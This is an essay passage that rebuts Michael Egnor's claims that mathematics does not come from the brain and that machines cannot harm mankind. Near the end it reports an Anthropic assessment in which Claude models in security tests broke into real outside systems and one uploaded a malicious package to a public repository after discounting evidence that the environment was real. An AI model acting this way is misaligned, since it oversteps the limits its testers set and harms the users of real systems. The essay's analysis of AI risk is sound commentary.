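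They do affect his argument about the brain. Egnor infers from the absence of "mathematics seizures" that mathematics doesn't come from brain tissue. But poking an electrode into the chips of the computer that proved the conjecture would not have produced a theorem. Richard Stevens, a lawyer and fellow of the Bradley Center, applies Egnor's book to AI in Mind Matters' *Brain Surgeon Shows Why AI Can Never Become Human*, and he too writes that outside stimulation of computer hardware only causes malfunctions. Stevens presents this as a difference between computers and minds, but surgeons find the same thing in the brain. If random current can't evoke mathematics from a computer, where the mathematics is entirely physical, then its failure to evoke mathematics in a patient is poor evidence that the patient's mathematics isn't physical.

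Egnor also argues from the effects of brain damage. On CrossExamined's *Scientific Evidence for the Soul with Neurosurgeon Dr. Michael Egnor* (2025), he described chatting with a woman about the weather and the hospital food while he removed a large part of her left frontal lobe. He said a computer wouldn't work very well after such a loss. That is true of most laptops, but neural networks can work well after losing many of their connections. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted at least half of the connections in several large language models, choosing them carefully, and the models performed nearly as well as before without retraining.

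### Malevolence and harm

Egnor ended the 2018 essay by predicting that machines "will never become malevolent and harm mankind". He acknowledged that people will harm others with machines, through malice or carelessness. He compared AI to a car, writing that when a car hurts someone, the malice or carelessness "is in the man, not in the car".

The first half of the prediction follows if malevolence requires a will and machines have none, but the second half doesn't, because a machine can do harm without a will. Most researchers who fear AI don't expect it to be malevolent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that the danger is a capable machine pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly.

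A 2026 case tests the comparison with cars. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic examined four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

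Egnor could fairly say that part of this incident supports his view. People made the configuration error, and we needn't suppose that Claude bore the repository's users any ill will. But the testers didn't tell the model to attack a real repository. It selected that step itself after receiving evidence that should have stopped it, and a car with a careless driver does nothing comparable.

A dog is a closer comparison. In Egnor's view, a dog has no free will, so it can't be malevolent in the human sense. It can still get out through a gate that someone left open and bite a child. Egnor would say the owner is to blame, and he would be right, but neighbours who know the dog will want a better fence as well as a more careful owner.
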